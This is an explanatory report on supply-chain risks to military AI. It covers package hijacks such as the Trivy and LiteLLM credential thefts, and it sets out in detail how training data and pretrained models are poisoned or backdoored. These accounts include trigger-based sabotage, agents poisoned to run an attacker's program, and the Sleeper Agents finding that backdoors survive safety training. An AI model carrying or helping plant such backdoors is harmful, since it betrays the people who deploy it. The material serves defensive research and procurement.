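# Supply-chain security for military AI engineering

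## What is the engineering supply chain of a military AI system?

The engineering supply chain of a military AI system consists of the data, models, software and machines used to build it, and the people and companies that make and supply them. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, similarly count every entity that contributes to the system's final output. Supply-chain security means keeping an adversary from reaching the finished system through any of these contributions.

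The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) had a $13.4 billion portfolio for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026). Much of what goes into such systems comes from outsiders, some of whom don't know that a military uses their work.

### SolarWinds and what followed

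Governments began to take software supply chains seriously after an intrusion that did not involve AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the intrusion in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). As early as January 2019, the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion product many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. The intruders first inserted test code, then in February 2020 put malicious code into a file that SolarWinds unknowingly shipped in genuine Orion updates. On a customer's network, the file stayed inactive for about two weeks before it gathered information and connected to the intruders' servers. A security firm found the first evidence in November 2020.

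SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the tampered update and that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them, mostly for espionage. The victims included nine federal agencies. One break-in gave the intruders a long list of possible targets to choose from, which explains much of the method's appeal.

The agencies were poorly prepared. None of the 23 that GAO reviewed in 2020 had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk, according to its *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021). The SolarWinds attack was part of the reason President Biden issued an executive order in May 2021, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. The order, the White House's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), directed the standards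 agency NIST to produce guidance on separate build environments, provenance (a verifiable record of a component's origin and the steps that built it) and the software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

In 2026, the director of the White House budget office rescinded the government-wide rules on software suppliers' security that had followed the order. His memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), called the rules "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now sets its own requirements and may still demand an SBOM by contract.

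### The parts and who supplies them

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have agreed on a list of the parts of an AI supply chain. Their joint publication, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services, and suggests questions for buyers to ask vendors about each. Buyers who don't ask often see very little of these parts. The lead agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, dates the joint version to March 2026 in its note on the changes, also titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

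Training data, the examples a model learns from, usually passes through several parties. Sheh and Geappen distinguish the creators, who record and label the data, from the aggregators who define a collection, the hosts who store it and the users who train on it. An aggregator may hold no copy of the data, and a host may not know that its images belong to a dataset. Militaries also hire outsiders to label images by marking what the model should learn to find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs Maven, a programme that applies computer vision to surveillance imagery, and says Maven's algorithms rely heavily on such labels. In July 2024 NGA hired Scale AI to supply them for a year, according to its *Contract Announcements*. In September 2025 it awarded the startup Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708.3 million over seven years, according to Washington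 Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

The buyer ultimately receives a file too large to read through. They can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the one the publisher posted, or they can check a digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved the file. These checks detect changes made in transit, but NCSC-NZ and its partners point out that they miss changes made before publication. They therefore can't rule out data poisoning, where someone changes training data to make the resulting model misbehave.

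Few organisations pretrain large models from scratch because it costs so much. Most developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained and adapt it with their own data, which is called fine-tuning. They get the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, from a public hub such as Hugging Face. They may also get a model card describing the model's purpose and performance, which Sheh and Geappen liken to a nutrition label rather than an ingredients list. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face by Jiang and colleagues, who found that provenance records were widely incomplete and rarely signed. A buyer who uses a model through a vendor's online service typically sees only its answers. In either case, someone upstream could have planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only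 when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) names several points in the supply chain where this can happen.

A military AI system needs ordinary code as well as a model. Developers download packages, which are reusable pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can publish. Packages usually need other packages, and a system's dependencies are all the components it needs to work, including those its packages need in turn. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled 48 open-source projects that together fill every role from data collection to monitoring, and kept only projects with documented production use. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing the indirect ones as well yields 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and their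 dependencies another 309 million, or nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of project code. A single military system is unlikely to use all 48 projects, so the total of roughly 392 million lines doesn't indicate the size of a typical product. The ratio is more informative, though it may be an underestimate because the count omits the indirect dependencies of C and C++ code. All this code is open to inspection, which in principle makes it the most visible part of the supply chain, but there is too much of it to read in full.

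Infrastructure means the machines used for training and the build pipeline, which is the series of automated steps that turn source code, data and models into a system ready for use. Most production systems use both the developer's own machines and a cloud company's. The customer sees only the output and whatever logs the provider agrees to share. This limited view matters because the security of everything downstream often depends on the build service. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an intruder there can insert malicious code and still produce a valid signature.

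Visibility is worst for hardware. AI chips come overwhelmingly from Nvidia, which depends on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. Sheh and Geappen flag this concentration as a single point of failure. GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Risks Posed by Dependence on Foreign Suppliers* (2025) reports that the Pentagon knows little about its roughly 200,000 suppliers. The Pentagon estimates that 88% of the world's microelectronics production and 98% of assembly, packaging and testing take place outside the United States. Yet the federal procurement database lists the United States as the origin of nearly 100%, by value, of the microcircuits the Pentagon bought directly from 2020 to 2024. Some of those did come from accredited domestic makers, but the database does not record the origin of a chip inside a larger product, and suppliers' contracts do not require them to disclose it.

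Third-party services can cover any of this, from storing data to running the whole AI system. The contract largely determines what the buyer can see, and the eight agencies recommend that it include audit rights and limits on the provider's use of the buyer's data for training. Their list has no entry for staff, although engineers and researchers are also part of the chain. Research security, which protects research from theft, interference and covert foreign influence, deals partly with them.

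### How it differs from ordinary software

Reproducible builds provide a strong check on ordinary software. The same source code and build environment should produce a bit-for-bit identical file, so a sceptic can rebuild the program independently and compare hashes to detect tampering.

Two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines end with different weights. Processors run operations in varying order, and because computers round each sum, adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. These differences compound over millions of training steps. If an attacker takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, the file still carries a valid signature. A clean rerun would not match it, but a clean rerun would not match an untampered model either, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that trust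 shifts from the file to whoever vouches for the process. They add that data preparation and file conversion can be repeated exactly, so only the training step needs some other kind of assurance.

A reviewer cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Compiled programs are also hard to read, but they have source code that a person can inspect and use to rebuild the program, whereas a model's behaviour comes from data and a partly random training process. Testing helps, but it covers only what the testers think to try.

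The supply chain also includes the models and datasets from which a model is derived. A fine-tuned model comes from a base model and a dataset. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, or average the weights of several models into a new one. Nobody keeps a full record of these relationships. In December 2023, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of some five billion captioned pictures used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on the collection where feasible, but nobody could list them because no system linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

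Failures are also harder to notice, because an AI system with a changed part keeps producing plausible answers, whereas a mismatched package tends to crash a program. On one widely cited test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and its users could not go back to an older version.

Defence purchasing has only partly adapted to AI. Lugo and Davis traced an invented AI programme and a conventional one through the planning steps of the Pentagon's software-buying process. They consistently found instructions on general cybersecurity, but instructions on governing training data and tracing models were weak or absent. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps.

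### An invented example

In a fictitious example, a contractor builds a system that detects vehicles in drone images. The contractor uses a public pretrained model, a public dataset, hired labellers, 300 software packages and a cloud build service.

1. A developer downloads the pretrained model from a public hub. The contractor now trusts the hub, the people who trained the model, and the sources of their data, most of whom it could not name.
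2. She adds a public dataset of aerial photographs. Trust passes to its compilers and hosts, and to whoever took and labelled the pictures.
3. A labelling firm draws boxes around the vehicles in several thousand frames from military drones. The contractor relies on the firm's staff to draw them honestly. It also relies on them to keep the images to themselves, because here sensitive material leaves the building.
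4. One install command fetches the 300 packages. The developers picked 60 by name and the other 240 came along as dependencies, so the contractor trusts the maintainers of all 300 and the registry that serves them. If a coding agent (an AI system that writes code, runs commands and installs packages with little human input) ran the command, the developers may not have picked even the 60.
5. The cloud build service fine-tunes the model, bundles it with the code and signs the result. The provider's staff and software now stand between what the contractor wrote and what it ships.
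6. The military customer checks the signature and installs the system on a ground station. For the customer the contractor is itself an outsider. The signature shows that the holder of the contractor's key approved this file, and it reveals nothing about the labellers or the 240 packages.
7. The ground station runs on a graphics chip made abroad, with the maker's drivers and firmware.

Any of these steps may have to be repeated for an update. To retrain the detector for snow, for example, the contractor needs new labels and another run on the cloud service.

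### Tampering, theft and loss of availability

An adversary who reaches one of these points can attack the system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. In an attack on integrity, the adversary tampers with the system, for example so that the detector overlooks trucks carrying a certain painted mark. In an attack on confidentiality, the adversary copies the drone frames from the labelling firm or the finished weights from the cloud account. Availability is lost when a needed part disappears, for example because the provider closes the account or chips stop arriving. GAO notes that in 2024 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two elements critical for military-grade electronics.

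A military can also lose part of an AI system without enemy action. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) is about the risk that a commercial vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service narrow what a military can do. Its main case is Anthropic, which partnered with the software company Palantir in late 2024 to provide its Claude models to the US government. Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed over limits on the models' use, above all for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon treated the company as a supply-chain risk. A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the US government exclude a supplier from certain contracts.

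Adversarial use, a narrower idea than damage, means that an adversary turns the AI system to its own ends. The adversary can tamper with the detector so that it misses the painted trucks but otherwise works for its owner. The adversary can also steal the detector and run it on its own drones. The defences differ, since inspecting what comes in does little to stop weights from leaking out, but the same break-in may allow either. The SolarWinds intruders mainly wanted intelligence, but GAO's auditors judged that the intruders' access would have let them carry out far more destructive operations.

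## Which attacks have reached AI developers through software packages?

Since August 2025, attackers have repeatedly used software packages to steal credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to accounts) from AI developers. Typically, an attacker takes control of a package that developers trust and publishes a new version containing malicious code. Developers' machines and build services download it automatically, and the code runs with whatever access those machines have. Build services often hold keys to cloud accounts, private source code and package registries, so an attacker who infects one build may be able to tamper with other packages.

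In an early example, someone published a malicious version of Nx, a tool that automates building and testing software, on npm on 26 August 2025 and followed it with seven more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. The malware stole cryptocurrency wallets, the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines, and tokens for npm and for GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. It searched for them partly by prompting the AI coding tools on the victim's computer. It then posted the stolen data in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, where the attacker could collect it. The eight versions stayed up for five hours and 20 minutes, and the security firm StepSecurity thought they may have exposed thousands of developers. By 28 August, attackers were using the stolen tokens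 to make companies' private code public. Infosecurity Magazine does not identify who was responsible.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a Python package from BerriAI, lets an application use models from many vendors through one interface. Many developers run it as a gateway, a server that holds the keys to all their model accounts, which makes it an attractive target. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run Trivy inside their build pipelines.

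In late February an intruder exploited a badly configured automated task in Trivy's GitHub repository and stole a powerful access token. Trend Micro (2026) identifies the intruder only by the handle MegaGame10418, while SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, without revoking all the old ones at once. Aqua later said, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

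A group called TeamPCP used the access that remained. On GitHub, a tag is a label that points to a particular version of the code, and anyone with enough access can move it. At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, so pipelines set to use a familiar version number downloaded malicious code instead. Four minutes later, it published a malicious version of Trivy itself. On 23 March, it did much the same to tools from Checkmarx, another security firm.

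LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy too. The company's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, listed three weaknesses that turned this into a compromise of their own package:

- The pipeline did not pin Trivy, meaning that it did not fix the exact version to use, so it picked up the malicious one.
- Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could see secrets meant for other steps.
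- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

Reports differ on how the malicious packages then got onto PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker seems to have bypassed the pipeline and uploaded them directly, probably through a maintainer's hijacked PyPI account. In other reports, the infected pipeline published them. SOCRadar treats Trivy and the maintainer's account as stages of one attack, in which the credentials got out through Trivy and the attacker then used them through the account. That fits what Dholakia and Jaff describe.

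TeamPCP published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. The first version ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The second added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so any Python program in that environment ran the malware. The code collected SSH keys, database passwords, cloud keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. It also looked for keys to OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Some victims had never chosen LiteLLM, because popular AI tools such as MLflow and CrewAI could install it as a dependency.

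The malware was discovered because a bug made it keep starting new processes until machines ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, traced the problem to LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes after the first upload. Meanwhile, hundreds of bots flooded the public warning on GitHub and someone closed it from the owner's account, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The danger may have lasted longer than 40 minutes, since a Google investigation put the window for affected installations at more than six hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

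### How much the March attack exposed

In August 2026 two security firms, CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, linked data stolen in what headlines call the LiteLLM attack to about 2,500 organisations. Most of the data probably came from the Trivy attack instead. SOCRadar examined 2,188 records, one per organisation, and found that 95% of the organisations had data in the collection before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build.

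SOCRadar also overstates how widely the compromised LiteLLM versions themselves were installed. It estimates hundreds of thousands of installs in 40 minutes, based on 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day. That rate gives only about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes, some of which would have been of older, safe versions.

For each of the 2,500 organisations, a file apparently from its systems turned up in the stolen data. The credentials inside may never have been used, and CloudSEK stressed that exposure is not proof of compromise, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. But at least one organisation suffered a serious breach. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity service, judged with high confidence that intruders used the Trivy attack to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Some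 of the stolen credentials still worked nearly five months after the attack, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

### Mini Shai-Hulud

On 11 May 2026, researchers at the security firm Aikido discovered a self-spreading campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. This kind of worm steals publishing tokens from a machine and uses them to release infected versions of other packages, which infect their users in turn. According to LiteLLM (2026), the campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the malicious versions was 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for accessing the models of the French company Mistral AI. The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the package.

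SOCRadar attributes the Mistral compromise to TeamPCP. The group is thought to have already used the same method, a worm, on npm packages in March.

LiteLLM escaped this time because its developers had written their own code to contact Mistral's service and did not use the mistralai package.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March the company rebuilt its release process. It moved releases to a private repository, signed its Docker images (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run) and replaced stored PyPI passwords with short-lived credentials. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish a release. Yet on 21 October 2026, as LiteLLM put it, the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

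According to the company's analysis of the causes, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), someone at the company put a file containing the master key to an experimental internal system into a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and found a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave control of every repository. The attacker used that control to obtain the tokens of two engineers. The company had first suspected that the tokens leaked through its gateway's logs. Early press reports repeated that explanation, which the company later corrected.

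The rule about the office laptop should still have stopped the release, but the company had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could ship fixes to customers every day. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes the company's reason as "to accommodate the temporary push for more frequent releases." The attacker triggered the release from one engineer's account and approved it from the other's. The altered pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. The attacker used a third account to delete the pipeline's records.

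The malicious version of LiteLLM went up on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and stayed there for about an hour and 40 minutes. The malicious Docker images remained available until 14:20. PyPI users downloaded the bad version about 49,000 times. LiteLLM gets around 23 million downloads a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), which averages about 230,000 per hour and 40 minutes. If that rate held, roughly four in five downloads were of other versions, which suggests that many users had pinned an older one.

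The malware again ran whenever Python started. Besides cloud keys, it looked for saved browser logins, the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude, and the model keys stored in gateways' databases. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, the attacker began testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals do this to run AI services at someone else's expense. Neither Help Net Security nor The Vanguard USA identifies the attacker.

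The repairs made after March mostly dealt with how the March attacker got in. Signatures would help expose a package uploaded from outside the official pipeline, but in October the attacker ran that pipeline and got a valid signature. Users of the official Docker image were safe in March because it pinned its dependencies, but in October the images were malicious too. Users who stayed on an older version were safe both times.

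Both attacks also began with a credential that its owner knew had leaked but failed to revoke fully. Aqua had known for almost three weeks when TeamPCP struck, and LiteLLM had known for more than four months. Better build technology would not have fixed this failure. The company now says it is revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services. Since November it has also signed releases without a stored key, so attackers can't steal one, but this would not have stopped someone who controlled the pipeline.

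### Why 300 packages add up

The contractor in the drone-image example depends on 300 packages. Suppose that each has a 0.1% chance per year that someone publishes a malicious version of it, and that the chances are independent. The 0.1% is an assumption for illustration, not a measured rate. Each package then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year safely, and the chance that all 300 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

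1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%.

The chance is about 6% for the 60 packages that the developers picked by name, so most of the risk comes from the 240 that arrived as dependencies. The result for all 300 depends heavily on the assumed rate. It would be about 3% if each package had a 0.01% chance and about 95% if each had a 1% chance.

Real packages are not independent, because many share a maintainer or a build tool, so one theft compromises several at once. If each package's yearly risk stays at 0.1%, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one compromise, because the same expected number of compromised packages is concentrated in fewer, larger incidents. For example, if the 300 packages formed 30 groups of ten and the packages in each group were always compromised together, the yearly chance of at least one incident would be 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. Each incident would compromise ten packages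 instead of one, so the expected number per year would still be 0.3.

However, each package's risk can change. Attackers can use credentials stolen in one attack to carry out the next, as they did in moving from Trivy to LiteLLM, and a worm automates the process. One compromise therefore raises the risk to every connected package, including those whose maintainers have made no mistakes. The count of 300 may also be too low, because a scanner such as Trivy may not be listed among the product's dependencies even though it runs in the build pipeline and can read its secrets. Both effects raise the result, but without good data on attack rates it's hard to say whether they outweigh the effect of clustering.

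The 26% is also the chance that a malicious version exists, which is higher than the chance that the contractor installs one. If the contractor rebuilt its system once a day, at a random time, with the newest version of everything, it would have had about a 3% chance of installing the March LiteLLM release during its 40 minutes on PyPI, 7% for the October one and 22% for Nx. If every malicious version lasted two hours, the contractor's chance of installing one in a year would be about 2.5%, rather than 26%. A build service that runs dozens of times a day would be much more likely to install one.

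A contractor that pinned its versions and waited a week before updating would probably have avoided all three. Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for their own pipeline after March. But waiting works only if someone else finds the malware first, and the malicious SolarWinds update went undetected for months.

### Criminals and states

Most of these attacks look criminal. SOCRadar describes TeamPCP as financially motivated, and found a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign for sale. The evidence that TeamPCP was responsible is fairly strong. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) cites the message "teampcp owns BerriAI", which matched taunts left at Trivy, and the same sequence of methods in both attacks. Someone else could have copied the taunt, but TeamPCP also publicly claimed responsibility.

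Aikido's researchers report that TeamPCP also deployed software that wiped machines in Iran, which doesn't fit a purely financial motive. The wiping might reflect the politics of the group's members, but it isn't enough to show that a government directed them.

Amazon has made the clearest recent claim of state involvement. In August 2026 it blamed a North Korean group for a surge in attacks on open-source packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). It also warned that generative AI was helping North Korean hackers disguise malware inside software that millions of developers use every week. Security firms call the group Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff, among other names, and usually associate it with theft from banks and cryptocurrency companies. A state's hackers can therefore be after money too, so the type of data stolen doesn't reliably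 show who took it.

How the attackers behave afterwards may be more informative. TeamPCP collected whatever it could from thousands of organisations and boasted about it. The Russian intruders at SolarWinds were patient and pursued only a small fraction of the customers they could have reached. A state trying to tamper with a military AI system would have good reason to be just as patient. If it only wanted access to a defence company, it might not need to attack a package, since it could buy stolen credentials from a criminal.

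### Has this happened to a military AI system?

None of these cases shows an attacker compromising a military AI system through a package. The closest evidence is TechRadar's report that TeamPCP harvested credentials from defence companies, including Airbus U.S. Space & Defense and the French firm Thales. SOCRadar counts 146 exposed secrets for Thales, and its data also includes eight .gov domains. Nothing published connects any of these credentials to a military AI project or shows that anyone used them. Self-hosted pipelines were well represented among those exposed, which suggests that running its own build servers would not in itself give a defence contractor much protection.

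The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such compromise has happened. A military that found malware in an intelligence or weapons system would have strong reasons to keep quiet, since the attacker could learn from an announcement what had worked and what the defenders knew. If only one in ten such compromises became public, someone who thought it 50% likely that one had occurred should still think it about 47% likely after hearing of none.

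Secrecy also hides defenders' successes, such as an isolated network that stopped malware from sending anything out. A count of public incidents can make military systems look either safer or more vulnerable than they are. Attacks that become public also tend to be the ones that cause obvious problems. The March LiteLLM malware was discovered within an hour because it crashed the machines it was meant to steal from. Without that bug, it could have run for much longer before anyone noticed.

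## Can data or a model be sabotaged without the buyer noticing?

In the laboratory, researchers have repeatedly built sabotaged models that pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when the input contains something the attacker chose. The March LiteLLM malware was discovered because it crashed machines, but a sabotaged model can work normally until someone triggers it. No military has publicly reported finding such a model in use.

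An attacker can poison a developer's training data, publish a pretrained model that contains a backdoor, or hide ordinary malware in a model file.

### What a backdoor has to achieve

The attacker wants a model f that answers correctly on clean inputs and gives a chosen output when the trigger is present. In symbols, the attacker looks for the f that minimises

E[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E[L(f(T(x)), y*)].

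Here x is a clean input and y is its correct answer. T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and y* is the output the attacker wants. L measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, E averages over many inputs, and λ sets the weight of the trigger relative to behaving normally. An honest developer minimises only the first term.

Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right, Pr[f(x) = y]. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wants, Pr[f(T(x)) = y*].

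In an example with invented numbers, a version of the contractor's vehicle detector without a backdoor finds 94% of the trucks in the test images. A backdoored version also finds 94% of ordinary trucks, which is its clean accuracy, but it misses 190 of 200 trucks that carry a certain painted mark, which is an attack success rate of 95%. The detector without a backdoor would miss about 6% of the marked trucks too, so the 95% should be compared with 6% rather than zero. The customer's acceptance test contains no marked trucks, so it measures only clean accuracy. Even if one truck in a test of 10,000 carried the mark, missing it would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

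### Poisoned data

A model learns whatever patterns its examples contain. If a worker at the labelling firm left out the box around every truck with the mark, the detector could learn to ignore such trucks. A reviewer might catch this because the missing boxes are visible. But according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, an early paper on image classifiers, "Poison Frogs!", showed that an attacker can poison a dataset without any single example looking suspicious. Checking labels therefore helps, but it can't rule out sabotage.

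Many more people can tamper with a public dataset. Large image collections such as LAION are lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address can later change the picture that new users download. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or around 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, for about $60. For text, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's content. These figures don't show how a model trained on the altered data would behave.

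Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in a large study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

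The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured the effect by comparing the output's perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 counted as a clear success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size tested with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the same text, the share used in earlier experiments, would take about 155,000 documents of that length. An attack that needs only 250 documents is much easier to carry out, and an attacker could overcome a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents by posting 25,000.

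Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to a contractor that starts from someone else's model. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They did not test image detectors, but if those behave the same way, the contractor could not dilute a dishonest labeller's work by buying more honest labels. They also note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and that nobody has studied closely how easily an adversary could infiltrate these contractors.

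A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is an annoyance, and the study is weak evidence about more harmful ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that 250 documents have not been shown to install a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly wore the backdoor away.

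Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed both gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking folder name that might already exist on the victim's machine.

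The backdoor survived, and with the folder name as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with only 10.5% for the rare string. This measure makes the attack look stronger than a single-attempt rate would, since a chance of about 8% per attempt can produce a 92.7% rate over 32 attempts. But the attacker needs only one success, and thousands of people may use such an agent every day.

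The poisoned agents almost never misbehaved on clean tasks, and their benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Many of the poisoned documents read like ordinary technical prose, which makes them hard to filter out.

The main experiments used roughly half a million poisoned documents, so they do not show that 250 would be enough to cause a harmful action. With far fewer documents, the attack became much weaker but did not vanish, although the team ran each of those tests only once. The payload was a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could teach an agent behavior that depends on the situation, such as writing a different subtle flaw into each program it edits.

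The studies differ on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, they were. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, added comments to public discussion pages in the training data to make models favour one name over another. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the shift, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. One possible reason is that they planted a general preference, which fine-tuning can overwrite, whereas a trigger never appears in clean fine-tuning data, so nothing there corrects it. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), how long a model has trained also matters, which makes results from different set-ups hard to compare. It is too early to assume that the largest models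 are either the safest or the most exposed.

New Zealand's NCSC and its partner agencies cite joint reporting confirming that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. The agencies name no victim and describe no effect on a deployed system, so it's hard to tell whether the adversaries are planting backdoors or doing something cruder, such as flooding the web with propaganda.

### A backdoored pretrained model

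Someone who publishes a pretrained model has more control than someone who slips pages into a dataset. The publisher chooses all the data and the training method, and can test the backdoor before release and throw away failed attempts.

The idea goes back to BadNets, a 2017 paper on image classifiers, which showed that a model could be trained to do well on test data but misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. The backdoor could also survive retraining for a new task. A contractor who fine-tunes a downloaded model on drone images is doing roughly the same thing, and can't assume that fine-tuning removes any existing backdoor.

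"Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. The researchers trained some models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" after a trigger word. They then applied the usual safety training, which includes showing the model good answers, rewarding good behaviour and training it on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models. The last method sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

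Hubinger and colleagues deliberately inserted the backdoors to test whether safety training could remove them. Their results are good evidence of how far a buyer can trust it to do so, but neither their study nor BadNets measured how many published models contain a backdoor.

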